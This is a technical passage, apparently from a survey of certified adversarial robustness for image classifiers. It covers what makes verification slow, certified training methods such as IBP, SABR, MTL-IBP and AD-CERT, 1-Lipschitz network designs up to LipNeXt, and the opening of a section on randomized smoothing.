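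The number of unstable neurons matters far more. ReluSplitter, a tool that researchers at George Mason University built to produce harder benchmarks, rewrites a network so that every output stays the same but more neurons are unstable. For example, a neuron whose input z always lies between 0 and 2 is stable and outputs z. The expression 1 + ReLU(z − 1) − ReLU(1 − z) also equals z, but it contains two unstable neurons. On a mix of original and rewritten cases, α,β-CROWN solved 77.7%, PyRAT 35.0% and nnenum 10.9%. The original cases came from older benchmarks, including ACAS Xu, on which all three tools solved at least 99% of cases.

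A larger radius has a similar effect because it widens the range of every neuron's input, so more neurons become unstable and each triangle gets bigger. Wider ranges in one layer widen the ranges in the next, so depth makes the problem worse.

Running time also depends on how close the true minimum is to zero. If the constant in the running example were 3.2 instead of 2.5, the linear bound would be 0.2, and one backward pass would prove robustness without any splits. With 2.5, the same relaxation fails. On a real test set, images far from any decision boundary take seconds, while images near one can use up the whole time limit. On CIFAR-100, many of α,β-CROWN's successful runs finished within 25 seconds, including about six seconds to start the program. A longer limit often helps little because the number of cases can double with each split, so doubling the time may allow only one more level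 of the tree.

Verifiers can also time out on non-robust images. Most tools begin with a quick attack, because finding a counterexample settles the question immediately. If the attack misses the counterexample, as in the example of the handwritten eight, there is no proof of robustness to find either, so the verifier keeps splitting until a subproblem is small enough to reveal the counterexample or time runs out.

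Transformers are harder to verify because they multiply neuron values together and use smooth functions such as the exponential. Fixing a ReLU as active or inactive makes it exactly linear, but splitting the range of a smooth function only improves the approximation, so the search may have to split the same neuron many times. To keep the transformer benchmark feasible, its designers cut the networks to two or three layers and tested a radius of 1/255. The networks classify only about 60% of unperturbed images correctly.

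Verification results also depend heavily on how the developers trained the network. The CIFAR-100 networks in the competition were trained with CROWN's bounds in the loss, so even their unsolved cases come from networks that were meant to be easy to verify. Another benchmark uses fully connected networks with seven layers of 250 neurons, some with standard training and some trained for verifiability. α,β-CROWN proved only 22 of its 180 cases and refuted 131, so even a better verifier could not have certified most of them.

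## Training a network that a verifier can certify

Ordinary training and adversarial training both produce networks that current verifiers can hardly certify. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025), in *CTBENCH*, trained a seven-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 on adversarial examples. Under strong attacks at radius 2/255, the network classified 72% of the test images correctly. They then gave a complete verifier 1,000 seconds per image. It failed on all of the first ten images, so they put the certified accuracy at roughly zero. Networks of the same design trained for verification reached certified accuracies between 56% and 64%.

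### Why a robust network can be hard to verify

The small network of the previous section has the margin 2.5 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂). Its true minimum over the box is 0.5, but intervals give only −1.5. Compare it with a network whose margin is

m = 2.5 − 2 ReLU(x₁).

The minimum is again 0.5, and the interval bound is now also exactly 0.5 because no terms have to cancel. The two networks are equally robust at this input, but only the second is easy to verify.

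Adversarial training searches for the worst input in the ball and lowers the loss there. Two networks can have the same loss at their worst inputs even when a verifier can certify only one of them, so adversarial training does not favor the certifiable one. Training on the verifier's bounds does favor it, because its upper bound on the loss is lower.

Large networks also differ in how many of their neurons are unstable, and a branch-and-bound verifier has to split on those neurons. Mao and colleagues estimated the number by adding random noise to an image 50 times and counting the neurons that switched between active and inactive. Adversarial training left far fewer unstable neurons than standard training, and certified training left even fewer. On MNIST at radius 0.1, the share of unstable neurons after training with interval bounds was about a third of the share after training with EDAC,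 a strong adversarial training method.

### Two bounds on the worst-case loss

Robust training tries to find weights θ that solve

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x′), y) ],

where y is the true label of image x and L is the cross-entropy loss. If m_i is the score of the true class minus the score of class i, that loss is

L = log(1 + Σ exp(−m_i)), summed over all i ≠ y.

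The loss is close to zero when every m_i is large and grows as any of them falls below zero. The inner maximum is as hard to compute as an exact certificate, so training methods replace it with a quantity that is easier to compute.

Adversarial training uses an attack, usually projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD starts at a random point in the ball, takes steps that increase the loss, and moves back into the ball whenever a step leaves it. The loss at the final point can't exceed the maximum, so it is a lower bound. IBP gives an upper bound, because it puts a lower bound on each m_i into the formula. Together,

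L_attack ≤ L_worst ≤ L_IBP.

In the first small network, the worst margin is 0.5 and the worst-case loss is log(1 + e^(−0.5)), or about 0.47. An attack that stopped at (0.5, 0), where the margin is 1.5, would give a loss of about 0.20. The IBP loss is log(1 + e^(1.5)), or about 1.70. The second network's IBP loss is 0.47, so minimising the IBP loss in training favours networks like the second.

Gowal and colleagues observed this in a network with two inputs and three hidden layers of 100 neurons. Early in training, the interval box was much larger than the set of outputs the network could produce, but it tightened as training went on. The effect also appeared on real images. On MNIST at radius 0.3, intervals alone left 8.21% of the test images uncertified, and a far slower exact solver reduced that only to 8.05%.

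### Raising the radius gradually

Minimising the IBP loss at the full radius from the first step works badly because the quickest way to shrink the intervals is to turn neurons off. Neurons that go inactive for every input rarely recover, so the network loses capacity before it learns to classify anything.

Gowal and colleagues therefore combined two losses,

L = κ L_clean + (1 − κ) L_IBP,

and changed two settings during training. The weight κ starts at 1 and falls to 1/2. The radius starts at zero, where the two losses are identical, and rises slowly to its target. In their ablation, a type of experiment that removes one component at a time, the gradual increase in radius proved necessary. The target may be larger than the radius the developer wants to certify. Their best MNIST networks for radii of 0.2 and 0.3 came from training at 0.4.

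Current schedules increase the radius over about half of training. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Mao and colleagues train for 240 epochs, or passes through the training set. They start with one epoch of ordinary training, raise the radius over the next 120, and stay at the full radius for the rest. They divide the learning rate by five at epochs 200 and 220. They also normalise the values before each ReLU, and they scale the initial weights so that interval widths grow at a constant rate, a technique Shi and colleagues introduced in 2021.

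### Why looser bounds train better networks

Training with CROWN usually gives worse networks than training with intervals, even though CROWN's bounds are tighter. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same MNIST network with five relaxations at radius 0.3. To measure each relaxation's tightness, they plotted the share of images it certified on a normally trained network against the radius and computed the area under the curve.

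| Relaxation used in training | Tightness | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals (IBP) | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| DeepZ (zonotopes) | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

CROWN-IBP (R) uses intervals for the hidden layers and CROWN's backward pass only for the output. hBox uses intervals for unstable neurons and exact linear expressions for stable ones, so its bounds are provably tighter than plain intervals on every network. It therefore certifies every image that intervals certify, and a perfect optimiser would never do worse with hBox than with intervals. In the experiment, hBox scored three points lower than intervals, so the shortfall must come from the optimisation.

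Jovanović and colleagues propose two causes. One is discontinuity, meaning that the loss jumps when a weight changes slightly. CROWN's rule for choosing the lower line of an unstable neuron causes such jumps. Take the margin 0.5 + ReLU(x + b), with x between −1 and 1. If b is zero or slightly negative, CROWN uses the line 0 and the bound is 0.5. If b is slightly positive, it switches to the line z = x + b and the bound drops to about −0.5, although the true minimum stays at 0.5. Gradient descent relies on the slope at the current weights, which doesn't reflect the jump. CROWN-IBP (R) and hBox also have jumps, and the researchers found many of them in a realistic network.

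DeepZ's loss has no jumps, but the other cause, sensitivity, still applies. A sensitive loss bends sharply as the weights change, so a gradient is accurate only for very small steps. DeepZ gives each unstable neuron a line of slope u/(u − l), where l and u are bounds that themselves depend on the weights, and the backward pass multiplies such ratios across layers. An interval bound is much simpler, because it is a linear function of the weights in any one layer as long as no weight changes sign and no bound crosses zero.

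These causes fit the ranking, but when the researchers modified relaxations to remove one fault, they often made another property worse.

A related explanation is that IBP training, unlike training with the tighter relaxations, pushes the network's propagation tightness towards 1. Propagation tightness is the width of the best possible output interval divided by the width that IBP computes. Both widths are for a linear approximation of the network near the image. For the ten layers in the previous section whose intervals came out 32 times too wide, the ratio is 1/32. Pushing it towards 1 strongly constrains the weights, which lowers accuracy.

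The paradox weakens at small radii, where that drawback is largest relative to the benefit. In Mao and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, CROWN-IBP's certified accuracy was 1.1 points higher than IBP's at 2/255 but 2.7 points lower at 8/255. Gowal and colleagues had seen something similar in 2018, when a tighter method beat theirs only on CIFAR-10 at 2/255.

### Mixing attacks with bounds

The IBP loss overestimates the worst-case loss, and the attack loss underestimates it. Most of the better recent methods aim for a value in between. Their losses are not upper bounds, so a low training loss doesn't prove that the network is robust. The certificates are still sound because a verifier computes them from the network after training.

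SABR, which Müller and colleagues published in 2023, propagates intervals from a smaller box. It runs an attack, places a box of radius λε around the point the attack finds, and shifts the box if necessary to keep it inside the original ball. In the first small network, the attack finds (1, 1). With λ = 0.1, the small box is centred at (0.9, 0.9), and the interval bound on the margin is 2.5 − 2.0 − 0.2 = 0.3. This is much closer to the true minimum of 0.5 than the full box's bound of −1.5. The best λ depends on ε. For CIFAR-10, Mao and colleagues used λ = 0.1 at ε = 2/255 and λ = 0.7 at ε = 8/255.

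TAPS divides the network instead. It propagates intervals through the first part and runs an attack on the second, so the intervals' overestimate partly cancels the attack's underestimate.

MTL-IBP, from De Palma and colleagues (2024), is simpler still. It takes a weighted average of the two losses,

L = (1 − α) L_attack + α L_IBP.

CC-IBP, from the same researchers, averages the margins first and then computes the loss. In the small example with α = 0.5, the average of 0.5 and −1.5 is −0.5, which gives a CC-IBP loss of 0.97. MTL-IBP averages the two losses, 0.47 and 1.70, which gives 1.09. Because cross-entropy is a convex function of the margins, the CC-IBP loss never exceeds the MTL-IBP loss for the same α.

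### Learning from an adversarially trained teacher

An adversarially trained network is accurate and hard to fool, but verifiers can't certify it. Two methods from 2026 use such a network as the teacher in distillation, where a second network, the student, learns to imitate the teacher's outputs or internal values.

AD-CERT, which Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, introduced, has the loss

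L = (1 − α) KL(P_teacher(x) ‖ P_student(x_adv)) + α L_IBP(x, y).

P denotes a network's class probabilities, computed from its scores (logits). KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they move apart. The teacher has the same architecture as the student, and its weights stay fixed. It receives the clean image x, while the student receives x_adv, the result of an attack on the student. The first term thus trains the student to match, on the attacked image, the teacher's probabilities on the clean image. The second term is the ordinary IBP loss, which makes the student verifiable and doesn't involve the teacher.

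The first term replaces the attack loss of MTL-IBP. A student that trains on plain labels can always lower its loss by making its margins larger, but a teacher's probabilities give it a finite target. If the teacher gives "cat" a probability of 0.8 and "dog" 0.1, the best difference between the student's two scores is log(0.8/0.1), or about 2.1. Melis and colleagues suggest that the finite target makes the loss smoother and therefore easier to combine with IBP. However, the term is no longer a true lower bound on the worst-case loss.

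CC-DIST, by De Palma, distils features from a teacher network into a student. It splits the network into a feature extractor and a final classifier, and penalises the distance between the teacher's features and a mixture of the student's attacked features and their interval bounds. It adds this penalty to the CC-IBP loss.

Melis and colleagues trained both methods with the same teacher, code and verifier. The table shows certified accuracy.

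| Setting | AD-CERT (logits) | CC-DIST (features) | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 65.20% | 59.80% | 5.40 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 35.60% | 34.55% | 1.05 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 27.68% | 23.57% | 4.11 |

The gap of 5.40 points probably overstates the advantage of logits. All the runs used AD-CERT's hyperparameters, and CC-DIST's own paper reports 64.60% at 2/255, less than half a point below AD-CERT's main result of 65.08%. Melis and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning could narrow the gap. CC-DIST also kept higher clean accuracy in all three settings, by 1.7 points on average. Besides distilling at different points in the network, the methods differ in that CC-DIST includes interval bounds in its distillation term.

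A cleaner test removed the IBP terms from both losses and measured how well the students resisted attacks. At 2/255, the two kinds of distillation performed almost equally. At 8/255, the student that learned from logits lost 0.8 points compared with its teacher, and the one that learned from features lost 5.0. Logits therefore do seem to transfer robustness better at the larger radius. Attacked images are essential in either case, since a student that matched its teacher only on clean images lost more than 41 points.

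Changes to AD-CERT itself had smaller effects. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, using a normally trained teacher lowered certified accuracy by 0.5 points, and showing the teacher the attacked image lowered it by 0.8 points.

### What fair tuning does to the ranking

New methods usually look better than old ones partly because their developers tune them harder. Most papers also copy the older methods' results from earlier papers, which used other schedules and verifiers. Mao and colleagues built CTBench to remove these differences. It puts eight training methods, two of them purely adversarial, into one codebase with the same seven-layer network. All the methods use the same random seed and verifier, and the same training schedule within each setting. The researchers tuned each method separately and corrected errors in batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's values using averages over the current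 batch of images. Some earlier code used different averages for the attack and the clean loss within a single training step.

Nearly every method improved, and the oldest methods often improved the most. The table compares MTL-IBP's lead over plain IBP, in points of certified accuracy, in the original papers and in CTBench.

| Setting | Lead in the original papers | Lead in CTBench |
|---|---|---|
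| MNIST, 0.1 | 0.43 | 0.11 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.52 | 0.10 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 10.39 | 8.42 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.47 | 0.13 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 8.22 | 7.91 |

On MNIST and on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, most of the newer method's lead disappears, and what remains is no larger than the variation between random seeds. The newer method is clearly better on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and on TinyImageNet. IBP's improvement on MNIST at 0.3 came mostly from tuning. Its published certified accuracy was 93.10%, the same hyperparameters gave 93.18% in the new code, and further tuning raised it to 93.80%.

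The methods also fail on many of the same images. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, 2,350 of the 10,000 test images could not be certified for a network trained with any of the six certified training methods. If the methods failed independently, the expected number would be 35. Some images seem to be hard for this whole family of methods, so training several networks and using whichever one certifies an image would help less than it would if their failures were independent.

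### Choosing the network, the loss weight and the verifier

The usual network is CNN7, which has seven convolutional and linear layers, with batch normalisation before every ReLU. In CTBench it has more than ten million parameters. Interval errors grow with depth, so it is better to add capacity by widening the layers than by adding more of them.

The weight α on the IBP loss matters most, and its best value varies widely with the radius. On CIFAR-10, both MTL-IBP and AD-CERT worked best with α = 0.01 at a radius of 2/255 and α = 0.5 at 8/255.

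The training method also determines which verifier the finished network needs. Mao and colleagues checked their CIFAR-10 networks at a perturbation radius of 2/255 with three verifiers. The last, MN-BaB, is a complete verifier that uses branch and bound.

| Training method | Certified by intervals | Certified by CROWN-IBP | Certified by MN-BaB |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 54.2% | 54.6% | 56.0% |
| SABR | 12.1% | 44.8% | 63.6% |
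| MTL-IBP | 0.6% | 23.3% | 64.4% |

MTL-IBP outperforms IBP only if there is time for branch and bound. A system that has to certify each image within milliseconds would do better with the IBP network, although its best possible score is lower. For offline certification, developers can save time by running faster verifiers first. Melis and colleagues begin with an attack, then try IBP, CROWN and α-CROWN, and run α,β-CROWN only on the images still undecided. Even so, certifying the CIFAR-10 test set at 2/255 took three days on part of one graphics card, compared with about seven hours for training.

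At that speed, nobody can run a full certification for every candidate α. Melis and colleagues chose their search range with the help of quicker measurements, such as the share of unstable neurons and the share of images that intervals certify. With too much regularisation, clean accuracy is low, intervals certify nearly as many images as a complete verifier, and certified accuracy almost equals accuracy under attack. The IBP network in the table shows all of these signs, with only 0.1 points between its certified accuracy and its accuracy under attack. When regularisation is too strong, lowering α raises both clean and certified accuracy.

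With too little regularisation, clean accuracy keeps rising while certified accuracy falls. More neurons become unstable, the verifier times out more often, and the gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack widens. Some gap is normal at small radii, such as the 3.3 points for the MTL-IBP network. At large radii there is less room to relax the bounds. Mao and colleagues found that at small radii the networks with the lowest propagation tightness had the highest certified accuracy. This pattern did not hold at 8/255, where networks with similar tightness differed widely in certified accuracy.

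## Building networks with a known Lipschitz constant

Melis and colleagues needed three days to certify the CIFAR-10 test set for one of their networks. Another family of networks needs no verifier, because its designers limit in advance how fast the class scores can change with the input. The limit is a Lipschitz constant L, a number for which

‖f(x′) − f(x)‖₂ ≤ L ‖x′ − x‖₂ for every pair of inputs x and x′.

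If L = 1, the network is 1-Lipschitz, and the score vector never moves further than the image does.

### From margin to radius

Suppose the network predicts class c, and let i be any rival class. A change δ to the image moves the score vector by some vector v of length at most L‖δ‖₂, so the lead of c over i changes by v_c − v_i. That is the inner product of v with a vector that has 1 in position c, −1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. This second vector has length √2, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the lead shrinks by at most √2 L‖δ‖₂. The prediction therefore holds as long as

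‖δ‖₂ < margin / (√2 L).

*Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) used this formula to certify networks. With L = 1, a margin of 0.6 gives a radius of 0.4243, just over 108/255.

The certified radius is the margin divided by √2 L, which replaces the weight-vector length used for a linear classifier. L is the same for every image, so the designer computes it once, and certifying an image then takes a single forward pass. The formula gives the radius directly, whereas the verifiers in the previous sections check one chosen radius at a time.

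A margin has to be judged relative to L, because multiplying every score by ten multiplies both the margin and L by ten. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) plots the margin around a CIFAR-10 image for two networks. In an ordinary 56-layer residual network, the margin is 10.2 at the image and falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A 1-Lipschitz network has a certified radius of about 0.24 at the same image.

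### Why ordinary networks give useless bounds

The easiest way to bound L is to multiply the constants of the layers. A weight matrix's constant is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector. ReLU has constant 1. Ten layers of norm 2 give a bound of 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and the margin of 0.6 then certifies a radius of only about 0.0004, roughly a tenth of the smallest change to a single stored pixel value.

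The product is a valid but pessimistic bound, because the true constant reaches it only if each layer stretches most in the direction that the previous layer stretched most. Suppose the odd layers double the first of two values and halve the second, while the even layers do the reverse. Every layer has norm 2, but each pair cancels out. Without activations, the ten layers return their input unchanged, so the true constant is 1.

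Tsuzuku and colleagues found that the product was about 40 times their estimate of the true constant in a network trained without regularisation. They based the estimate on the steepest gradients they could find, so the real factor may be smaller. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) reports a product on the order of 10⁷ for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network.

One could instead compute a separate, smaller constant for the neighbourhood of each image. Leino and colleagues prove that this is unnecessary in principle. If local constants certify a finite set of images, another classifier exists that gives those images the same labels and certifies them all with one global constant. This classifier's score rises steadily with distance from the decision boundary. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find such a classifier.

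### Layers that preserve length

Dividing each weight matrix by its spectral norm makes the network 1-Lipschitz, but it can also shrink useful information almost to zero. For example, if a layer doubles one value and halves another, the normalized layer leaves the first unchanged and divides the second by four. Ten such layers shrink the second value by a factor of about a million, so it contributes almost nothing to the margin.

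A matrix W is orthogonal if WᵀW = I, where I is the identity matrix. Orthogonal matrices preserve the length of every vector. If the layers use square orthogonal matrices, the product of those matrices is also orthogonal, so multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants gives the exact constant for the linear part of the network rather than an overestimate.

An ordinary gradient step would make the matrix non-orthogonal, so most methods train an unrestricted matrix V and compute the layer from it. Brau and colleagues collect the formulas, five of which are below. In these, A is V − Vᵀ, and D is a diagonal matrix whose diagonal entries are the row sums of the absolute values in VᵀV.

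| Layer | Formula | Property |
|---|---|---|
| SOC (matrix exponential) | W = exp(A) | orthogonal |
| Cayley transform | W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹ | orthogonal |
| BRONet (block reflector) | W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ | orthogonal |
| AOL (rescaling) | W = V D^(−1/2) | norm at most 1 |
| SLL (rescaling with a skip connection) | output = x − 2V D⁻¹ ReLU(Vᵀx + b) | 1-Lipschitz |

In two dimensions, A has one free parameter, t. The matrix exponential turns A into a rotation by t radians, and the Cayley transform turns it into a rotation by 2 arctan t in the opposite direction. The layer is therefore orthogonal whatever value of t gradient descent reaches.

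V has fewer columns than rows. The block reflector reverses the part of the input that lies in the space spanned by those columns and leaves the rest unchanged, so the output has the same length as the input.

AOL uses a formula that takes less computation, but the resulting matrix can shrink some vectors. Let V have columns (1, 0) and (1, 1). The row sums of VᵀV are 2 and 3, so AOL divides the columns by √2 and √3. The resulting matrix has norm 1, but in one direction it shrinks vectors to 0.41 of their length. If the columns of V are perpendicular, the result is orthogonal and no vector shrinks.

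All this takes more computation for convolutions. SOC applies a truncated series for the exponential to every input, so the extra computation remains after training. The Cayley and BRONet layers use a Fourier transform to split the convolution into a small matrix for each frequency, and then transform back. In *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness*, Hu, Leino and colleagues (2024) note that no theory shows one of these constructions to be better in general, so they compared them by experiment. *Orthogonium* (2026) packages many such layers in a library for PyTorch, a common framework for neural networks.

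### Why the activation matters

ReLU is 1-Lipschitz, but it erases the differences between negative values. This can shrink the output of a network whose layers are limited to norm 1. For example, an ordinary network computes the 1-Lipschitz function |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with weights (1, −1) in the first layer and (1, 1) in the second. Each layer has norm √2, so scaling both down to norm 1 reduces the output to |x|/2 and halves any margin that depends on it.

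The MinMax activation replaces each pair of values with the larger followed by the smaller. It only reorders values, so it preserves the length of the vector. Given x/√2 and −x/√2, it returns |x|/√2 and −|x|/√2, which a second layer with weights (1, −1)/√2 combines into exactly |x|. Using the absolute value itself as the activation also preserves length.

ReLU is less limiting in layers with a skip connection, such as SLL. Brau and colleagues cite a 2025 proof that 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLU can approximate any single-output 1-Lipschitz function on a bounded region.

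### Training for a large margin

The certified radii of a 1-Lipschitz network are always valid, but they're close to zero unless training enlarges the margins. Before computing the training loss, Tsuzuku and colleagues add √2 L c to every score except that of the true class, where L is the network's Lipschitz constant and c is the radius they want to certify. The loss is then low only if the true class leads by enough to certify radius c. If c is too large, the network minimizes the loss by returning the same scores for every image.

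GloRo, the method of Leino and colleagues, adds a "reject" output to the network. In its simplest form, the reject score is the highest rival score plus √2 L ε. If the predicted class still has the highest score, the prediction is certified at radius ε. Suppose L = 1 and the top two scores are 2.1 and 1.5. The reject score is 2.07 at ε = 0.4, so the prediction is certified, but it rises to 2.21 at ε = 0.5, so the network rejects the input.

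Training uses ordinary cross-entropy, with "reject" as an extra class that is never the correct answer. Because the reject score contains L, gradient descent also keeps L small. The layers need not be orthogonal. On CIFAR-10, the upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, computed as the product of the layer norms, was 15.8. The true constant was at least 11.0, so the bound was at most about 1.4 times the true constant.

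During training, GloRo estimates each spectral norm with a few steps of the power method, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and its transpose. After training, the power method must run once until it converges. Certifying all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images then took 0.4 seconds, compared with 5.8 seconds for an earlier method that uses local Lipschitz bounds and about 42 minutes for one based on convex relaxation.

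No loss can give every image a large margin, because the certified radii of two images from different classes cannot add up to more than the distance between them. Newer losses therefore control which images get larger margins. BRONet's loss puts less weight on images whose margin already exceeds the target, and the EMMA loss adapts the required margin for each image to the incorrect class with the highest score.

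### The ℓ∞ counterpart

For the ℓ∞ norm, the certified radius of a 1-Lipschitz network is half the margin. In this norm, the Lipschitz constant of a weight matrix is its largest row sum of absolute values, and networks that keep that sum at 1 have a basic weakness.

Suppose every pixel in an image is 0 or 1, and the label is "yes" if at least one of the d pixels is 1. Any two different images are at ℓ∞ distance 1, so an ideal classifier has a certified radius of 1/2. A weighted sum whose weights add up to 1 can't give every pixel a large weight. With equal weights, turning on one pixel raises the sum by only 1/d. In *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022) prove that for this rule and many similar ones, there are datasets on which no network of norm-bounded layers and elementwise activations can certify a radius above 1/(2d), however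 many layers it has. With 3,072 inputs, that is about 0.04/255. Natural photographs are a different kind of data, but rules of the form "any of these features is present" are basic to classification.

The maximum of the pixels solves the problem, since it jumps from 0 to 1 when any pixel switches on and is still 1-Lipschitz. ℓ∞-distance networks build this in. Instead of a weighted sum, each neuron computes

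‖x − w‖∞ + b,

the largest difference between its inputs and a stored vector w, plus a constant. By the triangle inequality, the output cannot change by more than the ℓ∞ size of the change to the input. With w = 0 and b = 0, the neuron returns the maximum of pixels that are 0 or 1. Zhang and colleagues show that two layers of such neurons can represent any function of 0–1 inputs, whereas MinMax networks need a depth that grows with d for some of them.

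SortNet sorts the differences from largest to smallest and adds them up with weights proportional to 1, ρ, ρ² and so on, for some ρ between 0 and 1. Setting ρ = 0 gives the ℓ∞-distance neuron. Sorting at every neuron would be slow, so during training SortNet keeps each difference with probability 1 − ρ and takes the largest one kept, which on average equals the weighted sum. On a reduced version of ImageNet, SortNet beat the best earlier result in 1/22 of the training time.

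### LipNeXt

Lipschitz networks long had too little capacity. Hu and colleagues reported in 2024 that one of the best designs improved little with more than about a dozen blocks and could not fully fit the CIFAR-10 training set. They suspected that slight looseness in each layer's bound compounds with depth. Computing orthogonal weights at every training step also made large networks slow to train.

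Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, store the orthogonal matrix itself and update it so that it stays orthogonal. If X is the current matrix and G the gradient of the loss, the basic update has three steps:

1. Compute XᵀG and keep only its skew-symmetric part, S = (XᵀG − GᵀX)/2. The discarded part would stretch X instead of rotating it.
2. Compute the matrix exponential exp(−ηS), where η is the step size. The result is a small rotation.
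3. Multiply X by this rotation. The product of two orthogonal matrices is orthogonal.

LipNeXt combines this with running averages of the gradient, as in the optimiser Adam. The steps are small, so a few terms of the series for the exponential are enough. When the exponent has norm below 0.05, LipNeXt stops after the squared term, and the first omitted term is at most about 0.00002 in size. These errors still accumulate, so once per epoch the method replaces X with the nearest orthogonal matrix. It also uses Lookahead, which every few steps keeps only half of the total movement over those steps.

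This kind of update works on square matrices but not on convolution kernels, so LipNeXt needs another way to combine neighbouring pixels. Its designers considered convolutions that wrap around at the edges and treat each channel (a grid of values, like the red, green and blue grids of a photograph) separately. They proved that such a convolution preserves all distances only if its kernel has a single nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. The convolution then shifts the grid and may also flip the sign of every value.

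The case of a single row of pixels shows why a convolution that preserves length can have only one nonzero kernel entry. A row with one lit pixel turns into a copy of the kernel, so the kernel must have length 1. A row with two lit pixels has length √2 and turns into the sum of two shifted copies, which has the same length only if the copies are perpendicular. If the kernel has more than one nonzero entry, the two pixels can be placed so that the last nonzero entry of one copy overlaps the first nonzero entry of the other, and no other nonzero entries overlap. The product of these two entries is not zero, so the copies are not perpendicular.

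This argument holds only if the grid is at least 2k − 1 pixels wide for a kernel of width k, a condition the published theorem omits. On a ring of three pixels, the kernel (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) also preserves every length. The omission hardly matters in practice, because a 3 × 3 kernel needs a grid only five pixels wide.

Each LipNeXt block therefore rotates the channels with an orthogonal matrix, moves a sixteenth of them by one pixel in each of the four directions, and rotates them back. It then applies a second orthogonal matrix and takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels. The rotations differ between blocks, so each block moves different combinations of channels. Before the first rotation, the block adds a learned number for each position, which keeps information about where a feature came from available to later layers.

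The table shows how certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 changed when Hu and colleagues altered one part of a network with 256 million parameters.

| Version | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Full design | 73.2% | 44.1% |
| No shift | 53.6% | 32.0% |
| All channels shifted | 67.4% | 39.1% |
| No position numbers | 72.1% | 43.2% |
| Zeros at the edges instead of wrapping | 72.6% | 43.7% |
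| No return to the nearest orthogonal matrix | 72.3% | 43.3% |
| No Lookahead | 72.4% | 43.5% |
| MinMax activation | 72.7% | 43.5% |
| Absolute value of all channels | 72.5% | 43.2% |

The shift is clearly essential, and so is leaving most channels in place. Each of the other changes lowers accuracy on both datasets, but by about one point or less, so part of the difference could be chance variation between training runs.

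To test scaling, the researchers trained networks of different sizes on 400 randomly chosen ImageNet classes and measured their certified accuracy at radius 1. Both series below start from a network of about 64 million parameters and double its size four times.

| Parameters | 32 layers, increasing width | Width 2,048, increasing depth |
|---|---|---|
| 64 million | 22.9% (width 1,024) | 22.4% (8 layers) |
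| 128 million | 24.5% (width 1,456) | 24.7% (16 layers) |
| 256 million | 26.2% (width 2,048) | 26.2% (32 layers) |
| 512 million | 28.2% (width 2,896) | 26.9% (64 layers) |
| 1 billion | 30.0% (width 4,096) | 26.8% (128 layers) |

Each doubling of width continued to add almost two points, while extra depth stopped helping after 64 layers. The finding about depth is shaky because the paper gives two results for the combination of 128 layers and width 2,048: 26.8% here and 28.9% in a separate comparison of networks with a billion parameters. In that comparison, 32 layers still worked best.

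On the full ImageNet dataset, the billion-parameter LipNeXt trained in 8.9 minutes per epoch on a machine with eight Nvidia H100 processors. BRONet, with 86 million parameters, took 10.5 minutes. Much of LipNeXt's speed comes from using bfloat16, a compact 16-bit number format. BRONet's Fourier transforms require complex numbers at higher precision, and LiResNet, a GloRo-trained network, sometimes overflowed in bfloat16. The two-billion-parameter LipNeXt took 17.8 minutes per epoch, and its certified accuracy at radius 1 was about eight points above LiResNet's.

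### What the certificate demands

The certificate is deterministic. The Lipschitz constant L behind it can also be used in conformal prediction, which returns a set of labels that contains the true one with a chosen probability. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (Massena, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) uses L to work out which further labels the set must include to keep that guarantee under attack, with almost no extra computation.

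However, the designer can only use layers whose Lipschitz constant can be bounded. This rules out standard attention, the core of transformers, which multiplies inputs by one another and has no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. The network also has to be trained from scratch, because converting an existing classifier with a Lipschitz bound in the millions would leave no usable certified radius.

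The guarantee is also specific to one norm. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ2 ball needs a radius of 1.74 to contain every ℓ∞ perturbation of up to 8/255. To certify that radius, a 1-Lipschitz network would need a margin of 2.46, about four times the 0.6 that certifies an ℓ2 radius of 108/255.

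## Certifying by adding random noise

Randomized smoothing runs a network on many noisy copies of an image, counts the predicted labels, and computes a certified radius from the counts. It uses only the network's outputs, so the network can have any architecture and size, whereas verifiers bound a network layer by layer and Lipschitz certificates need layers with a known constant. However, the certificate applies to a new classifier built from the noisy predictions, and it holds with high confidence rather than certainty.

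Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved the standard theorem in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). Two earlier groups had proved guarantees for the same kind of classifier, but with smaller radii.

### The smoothed classifier and its radius

Let f be the base network, and let ν be Gaussian noise that changes every pixel value independently with standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier g returns the label that f gives most often under this noise:

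g(x) = the class c for which P(f(x + ν) = c) is largest.

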